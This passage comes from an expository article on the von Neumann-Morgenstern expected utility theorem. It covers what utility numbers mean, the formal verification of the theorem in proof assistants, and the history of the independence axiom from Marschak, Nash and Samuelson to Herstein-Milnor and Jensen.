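Several early critics missed this distinction. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, Samuelson and the economist William Baumol objected around 1950 that expected utility seemed to return economics to the time before Pareto. Baumol had changed his mind by 1958, when he wrote of a "cardinal utility which is ordinal".

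### Does utility measure strength of preference?

We cannot infer from the ratio of 3 to 7 that the person cares more than twice as much about getting coffee instead of milk as about getting tea instead of coffee. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed this inference among common fallacies in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957).

Suppose Clara and David both find coffee as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk. Clara feels that coffee is seven tenths of the way from milk to tea, and she weighs satisfactions by their probabilities. David feels that coffee is only halfway, but he dislikes uncertainty, so he wants better than even odds of tea before he gives up coffee. They can still rank every lottery over the three drinks in the same way. If they do, both satisfy the axioms, and both have utilities of 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for milk. Those numbers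 match Clara's feelings but not David's, and nobody could tell the two apart from their choices between lotteries.

The same ambiguity affects money. Suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root. An even chance of 0 or 100 euros then has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 euros for certain, although the gamble pays 50 on average. The curve of the utility function represents this caution, which could arise because each further euro brings less satisfaction, as Bernoulli would have said, or because the person simply dislikes risk.

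One could defend the psychological reading by assuming that a reasonable person, like Clara, takes a risk exactly when the satisfactions, weighted by probability, favour it. That may be good advice, but it is not part of the four axioms. One could also define "strength of preference" as whatever the gambles measure, but then David would be wrong about his own feelings by definition, and explaining his choices by the strength of his preferences would be circular.

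We can use Alt's comparisons between pairs of options to treat this as a question of fact. If David can report that the step from milk to coffee feels equal to the step from coffee to tea, we can build a second scale from his reports and compare it with the scale from his gambles. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that these are different procedures and needn't produce the same numbers. The critics of the psychological reading seem to be right about what the theorem proves. Whether the two scales agree for most people is a separate question, and answering it requires the introspective reports that Allen, von Neumann and Morgenstern distrusted.

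The proof constructs utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries, so it is misleading to say that someone prefers tea to coffee because tea has more utility.

### Why the numbers don't compare people

The theorem applies to one person at a time, and each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. For Ann and Ben, the two guests in the previous section, tea and coffee each had a total utility of 4. But Ben's numbers describe his preferences equally well when doubled, and the totals then become 5 for tea and 7 for coffee. No choice that Ann or Ben would make can show which totals are right.

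Giving everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0 fixes each person's utility scale, but only by convention. Suppose Ann mildly dislikes milk and Ben is dangerously allergic to it. If both like tea best and milk least, the convention makes the difference in utility between milk and tea the same for both. A host who wants to take the allergy into account needs other evidence about how the two guests' lives would go, or a moral view about how to weigh them.

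### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) published a proof for the assistant Isabelle. It shows that, for finitely many outcomes, a utility function u exists if the axioms hold, and the converse. The argument takes a page or two in prose, but their formal version has almost 2,400 lines and over 120 lemmas, according to their paper *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*. Their main theorem doesn't include the uniqueness of u.

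Some of the extra length comes from steps that a reader hardly notices. Independence, as usually written, puts the shared lottery second in both mixtures, but the proof that U averages over mixtures also needs to replace the second lottery while the first stays fixed. Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, gives this step its own lemma and comments that it "is never mentioned in literature anywhere". The code also shows where each assumption is used. For example, monotonicity needs neither continuity nor a finite set of outcomes.

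However, a computer can't tell whether the axioms describe anyone. Continuity, in the form used here, applies when p ≻ q ≻ r. Suppose someone relaxes this to p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r, but still requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse. The axiom then covers the case where q is p itself, which requires a mixture of p and r that is better than p. Independence rules this out, because adding a chance of something worse can't improve p. Only people who are indifferent among all lotteries could satisfy both axioms, so the theorem would apply to no one else, even though it would remain true and a proof assistant would accept a correct proof of it.

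Parsert and Kaliszyk also start from p ≽ q ≽ r, but they require only a mixture that is exactly as good as q, and they allow weights of 0 and 1. When q is p, a weight of 1 on p meets the condition. Proving the converse would also expose the mistake, because an ordinary expected-utility maximiser violates the faulty axiom and the proof would fail.

Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, describe a similar mistake in their work on a different theorem, which concerns utilities that add up across the parts of a bundle. For the uniqueness proof, they first wrote a condition that required one fixed difference in utility to equal any given difference. While working in the proof assistant Lean, they found that a simple model with additive utilities violated this condition, and they corrected it by letting the fixed difference vary. They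 also prove that each condition still missing from their construction holds whenever an additive utility representation exists, so that they don't try to derive something false.

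## How did the axioms of 1944 become the four taught today?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms for abstract objects that they called utilities, rather than for lotteries. A person can rank these objects, and they can be mixed with one another. In the table, a, b and c are such objects, and α and β are numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
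| (3:A:a) | Exactly one of a = b, a > b and b > a holds | Two utilities are either the same or one is higher |
| (3:A:b) | If a > b and b > c, then a > c | The ranking is transitive |
| (3:B:a) | If b > a, then αa + (1−α)b > a | Mixing in something better is an improvement |
| (3:B:b) | If a > b, then a > αa + (1−α)b | Mixing in something worse does harm |
| (3:B:c) | If b > c > a, then c > αa + (1−α)b for some α | A small enough chance of b doesn't lift a above c |
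| (3:B:d) | If a > c > b, then αa + (1−α)b > c for some α | A small enough chance of b doesn't pull a below c |
| (3:C:a) | αa + (1−α)b = (1−α)b + αa | The order of the two parts doesn't matter |
| (3:C:b) | α(βa + (1−β)b) + (1−α)b = αβa + (1−αβ)b | Mixing in two stages is the same as mixing in one |

The first group contains completeness and transitivity, and the last two axioms of the second group are a form of continuity. Independence is not among the axioms. The closest ones, (3:B:a) and (3:B:b), compare a mixture only with one of its own ingredients, whereas independence compares two mixtures that share a third ingredient.

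The list looks too weak to prove the theorem. Suppose a person gives each lottery over tea, coffee and milk the score

(chance of tea + chance of coffee) / (1 + chance of coffee)

and prefers the lottery with the higher score. Coffee for certain scores 1/2, and so does an even chance of tea or milk, so the person finds them equally good. Now mix each of them half-and-half with milk. The first becomes an even chance of coffee or milk, which scores 1/3. The second becomes a one-in-four chance of tea, which scores 1/4. The person now prefers the first, which violates independence, so no expected utility fits these preferences.

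Yet this person satisfies every line of the table if its letters stand for lotteries and its equals sign for indifference. The scores rank all lotteries and change smoothly with the probabilities, and the score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its parts. Under this reading, the axioms would not imply the theorem.

### What the word "utilities" assumes

The theorem is correct because the objects correspond to indifference classes, as Fishburn and Wakker explain, rather than to individual lotteries. An indifference class is the set of all lotteries that are exactly as good as a given one. Coffee for certain and the even chance of tea or milk are different lotteries, but if a person is indifferent between them, they belong to the same class and count as one utility. Axiom (3:A:a) therefore has an equals sign where a modern axiom would have indifference.

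To mix two classes, we have to pick a lottery from each, mix those, and see which class the result belongs to. This gives a definite answer only if it doesn't matter which lotteries we pick. In symbols, whenever p ∼ p′, we need

αp + (1−α)q ∼ αp′ + (1−α)q

for every q and α. This is independence, stated for indifference. The person with the scores shows what happens without it. Mixing the class that contains coffee with the class that contains milk gives one answer if we pick coffee and another if we pick the gamble on tea. For this person the expression αa + (1−α)b has no meaning, so the axioms don't apply.

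Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the assumption in a single step, arguing that people can combine imagined events with probabilities and that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". This doesn't follow, because being able to mix lotteries doesn't guarantee that one can mix classes of them.

They had physical quantities in mind, such as mass. If object A has the same mass as A′, then A joined with B has the same mass as A′ joined with B. We can therefore add masses without asking which objects they came from. People established this by experiment, and it doesn't hold for some other quantities. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin, 2001) reports that mixing two different petrols that both have octane number 100 can produce one with octane number 105, whereas mixing either with itself leaves the number at 100. The octane number of a mixture therefore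 depends on which petrols are mixed, and not only on their octane numbers. Experiments on Allais's choices suggest that, for many people, the value of a mixture of lotteries likewise depends on which lotteries are mixed, and not only on how much the person values each one.

The mathematics of 1944 is nonetheless sound. Fishburn and Wakker object to the starting point, as Marschak had in 1950, because people choose between lotteries, and an observer can find out which lotteries belong to the same class only by watching those choices. If the assumption is stated as an axiom about lotteries, it can be tested.

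### Two coin tosses or one draw

Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get milk or a second toss, and the second toss decides between tea and milk. Under axiom (3:C:b), this is equivalent to a single draw with a one-in-four chance of tea. But someone who enjoys suspense might prefer the two tosses, and someone who dislikes waiting might prefer the single draw.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves asked whether a person might get pleasure or displeasure merely from taking a chance, which an average of utilities would leave out. They admitted that axiom (3:C:b) comes closer than any of their others to excluding such a feeling, but they thought the axiom reasonable given the psychology then available to economists. In the 1947 appendix, they suggested that a theory with a utility of gambling would have to drop this axiom or change it radically. They hoped somebody would develop such a theory,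 and expected the mathematics to be difficult.

Readers have often missed this point, according to Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*. The theory does allow people to gamble. Someone for whom each extra euro adds more utility than the last would prefer an even chance of 0 or 100 euros to 50 euros for certain. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, wrote that gambling is compatible with the axioms but a "love of danger", or liking risk for its own sake, is not. A climber who wants to survive but prefers a slight risk of death to none would violate (3:B:b), because adding a worse outcome would make the climb better for them.

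The modern version has no axiom corresponding to (3:C:b). Its lotteries are lists of probabilities, and the two tosses have the same list as the single draw, so they are the same lottery and (3:C:b) is simple arithmetic. Someone who prefers the two tosses therefore doesn't violate any of the four axioms. The notation can't express their preference unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

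### How economists found the missing axiom

In the late 1940s several people noticed that anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy independence, and that the book didn't list it. Kenneth Arrow later recalled conversations about it in the corridors of RAND, a research organisation in California, and with Savage and the statistician Herman Rubin. Rubin stated the condition in 1949, in the abstract of a lecture and in a working paper. His version used ≽ and was an "if and only if" statement, like the independence axiom in the modern list.

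Norman Dalkey, who took part in the conversations at RAND, may have been the first to see where the assumption was implicit in the book. In a 1949 paper, he proposed reading the book's utilities as indifference classes and pointed out that this reading strictly needs a further axiom. If two objects have the same utility, then combining each with the same third object must give options of equal utility. According to Fishburn and Wakker, few people noticed his point.

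The condition first appeared in a journal in April 1950, when *Econometrica* printed papers by Marschak and by the young mathematician John Nash. Marschak had circulated a version in 1948. He restated his four postulates a year after publication, and they apply directly to lotteries:

- I. The person ranks all lotteries, completely and transitively.
- II. If p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q, where weights of 0 and 1 count as mixtures.
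- III. There are two lotteries that are not equally good, each of which gives every outcome some chance.
- IV. If p ∼ q, then αp + (1−α)r ∼ αq + (1−α)r for any r and any α strictly between 0 and 1.

The third postulate is necessary, though it looks odd. Consider again the person for whom any chance of tea, however small, is as good as tea for certain. This person satisfies postulates I, II and IV but violates III, because every lottery that gives both tea and milk some chance is equally good to them.

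Marschak's proof is geometric. The standard proof compares each lottery with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, whereas Marschak treated the probabilities in a lottery as the coordinates of a point. With three outcomes, these points form his triangle, where the indifference curves are straight and parallel. With more outcomes, postulate IV likewise makes the sets of equally good lotteries flat and parallel. One can then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their coordinates, choosing the weights so that the sum is constant within each set and higher for better lotteries. The weights are the utilities of the outcomes, so the sum is expected utility.

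The second paper, Marschak's *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (1951), proves the converse, that a person who maximises expected utility must satisfy postulate IV. ("Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility.) Given the other three postulates, accepting IV is therefore equivalent to maximising expected utility. Marschak was still unsure how postulate IV related to the book's axioms, and wrote only that it was "possibly equivalent" to some of them.

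### Did Nash find it on his own?

Nash needed numerical utilities for a theory of bargaining. He assumed that a lottery can be replaced by an equally good one, and stated without proof that a utility like the one in *Theory of Games* follows. He cited nobody else for this condition and didn't present it as new.

*Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that Nash worked independently of Marschak, whose paper grew out of exchanges with colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an institute for mathematical economics. *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* (Wakker, 2015) describes the letters behind this argument. Samuelson wrote in 1992 that "Nash was a loner" and that he knew of no influences on Nash. In his letters, Arrow mentions Marschak's discussions with younger colleagues but doesn't place Nash among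 them.

These recollections date from some forty years later, and a name missing from them is weak evidence. Nash's own account is more useful. Wakker met him at Tilburg University in 1998 and reported that Nash, when writing the paper, had believed that both the condition and its consequence were already known. This fits the offhand way the paper introduces them, and makes it likely that Nash took independence to be part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which in a sense it was.

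### Why Samuelson got the credit

Samuelson learned of the axiom from Marschak in 1950 and proposed the name "strong independence". Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that conditions like (3:B:a) and (3:B:b) were enough for expected utility, but Samuelson soon persuaded Savage by letter that they were not.

In October 1952 *Econometrica* published a discussion of the independence axiom that included Samuelson's *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). An editorial note attributed the axiom to Samuelson, though he named Marschak, Nash and Dalkey in a footnote. He didn't cite the 1950 papers, and several later writers treated him as the inventor, which Fishburn and Wakker consider a mistake.

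Dalkey's explanation finally appeared in print in the same discussion. Malinvaud (1952) showed in *Note on von Neumann-Morgenstern's Strong Independence Axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed independence when they moved the mixing operation from lotteries to indifference classes. By then economists had also debated the question at the Paris symposium where Allais challenged Savage.

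Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to the third edition (1953) that their choice of "natural operations" already covered "the relevant substrate of the Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'". This is a fair defence of their theorem, but a reader of that edition still has to work out that mixing utilities presupposes the axiom.

### Herstein and Milnor's half-and-half axiom

Two mathematicians combined the abstract style of 1944 with an explicit independence axiom. Herstein and Milnor (1953), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*, began with what they called a mixture set. In the form given by Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, this is any set in which two elements x and y and a weight α from 0 to 1 determine a further element, αx + (1−α)y, such that

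- 1x + 0y = x
- αx + (1−α)y = (1−α)y + αx
- λ[αx + (1−α)y] + (1−λ)y = λαx + (1−λα)y, for any λ from 0 to 1.

The last two rules are (3:C:a) and (3:C:b). The difference from 1944 is that two distinct elements can now be equally good, so the rules for mixing assume nothing about preferences. Those come in three axioms:

1. The relation ≽ is complete and transitive.
2. Continuity holds in its closed-set version: for any x, y and z, the weights α at which αx + (1−α)y ≽ z form a closed set, and so do the weights at which z ≽ αx + (1−α)y.
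3. If x ∼ z, then ½x + ½y ∼ ½z + ½y for every y.

If all three hold, there is a function U that ranks the elements in order of preference and assigns each mixture the weighted average of its components' values. U is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The third axiom is independence for even chances only. Denti notes that this makes the theorem much harder to prove, because one first has to extend the axiom to other weights. Suppose x ∼ z, and we want to replace x with z in ¼x + ¾y. This mixture is an even mixture of y and ½x + ½y. By the axiom, ½x + ½y ∼ ½z + ½y, so we can apply the axiom again to replace the first with the second in the larger mixture. For a weight of ¾, we take an even mixture of x and ½x + ½y and replace the two parts one after the other. If the swap works at two weights, it also works at the weight halfway between them. Starting from 0 and 1, repeated halving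 therefore extends it to every weight between them that is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

Halving never reaches one third, so the proof uses continuity for that weight. Suppose x and z are better than y, and ⅓x + ⅔y is better than ⅓z + ⅔y. By the second axiom, the mixture with x would remain better if we lowered the weight of x slightly, to some fraction β that halving reaches. We can swap x for z at that weight, so βz + (1−β)y would be better than ⅓z + ⅔y, although it contains less of z. But z is better than y, so reducing its share can't improve the mixture, which also follows from the three axioms with a few more steps. Exchanging x and z rules out the opposite preference, and similar arguments cover the cases where y is better than x and z or just as good. Once the swap works at every weight, the proof can continue as usual.

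Marschak had needed finitely many outcomes so that lotteries could be points in ordinary space, though Rubin had treated the infinite case. Other authors had assumed a topology, a rule for deciding which lotteries are close to one another. Herstein and Milnor needed neither assumption. Their closed sets are sets of weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcomes may include every possible sum of money. The theorem also gives a utility to a single lottery with infinitely many prizes, such as Cramer's coin game, but showing that this utility is the average over its prizes requires further assumptions.

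Mixture sets are so general that some of them hardly resemble lotteries. One of Mongin's examples has three drinks, and every genuine mixture of two different drinks is tea. The example obeys all three rules for mixing. The theorem holds there too, but only for a person who finds the three drinks equally good.

Mongin also found that the rules assume less about two-stage gambles than most people had thought. They simplify a gamble only when the same element turns up at both stages. For example, suppose a gamble gives a ¼ chance of tea and otherwise a second draw, with a ⅓ chance of coffee and a ⅔ chance of milk. Exchanging tea and coffee leaves the overall probabilities at ¼ for tea, ¼ for coffee and ½ for milk, but the rules don't imply that the two gambles are the same element. The theorem still gives them equal utility, so indifference between them follows from the axioms. Mongin doubted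 that deriving this indifference instead of assuming it was a real gain, because the framework can't define a one-stage lottery over three drinks. He recommended adding the stronger rules that hold for ordinary lists of probabilities.

### The version in textbooks

Most textbooks now follow the Danish economist Niels Erik Jensen, whose *An Introduction to Bernoullian Utility Theory* appeared in 1967. Jensen returned to ordinary lotteries and stated independence for strict preference: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. The axiom does not assume the converse. The person who likes any chance of tea equally well violates it, because they prefer tea to milk but become indifferent once each is mixed with tea.

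The modern list uses Jensen's continuity axiom, which is (3:B:c) and (3:B:d) with the letters standing for lotteries. (3:B:a) and (3:B:b) no longer need to be separate axioms, because they follow from strict independence when r is p or q.
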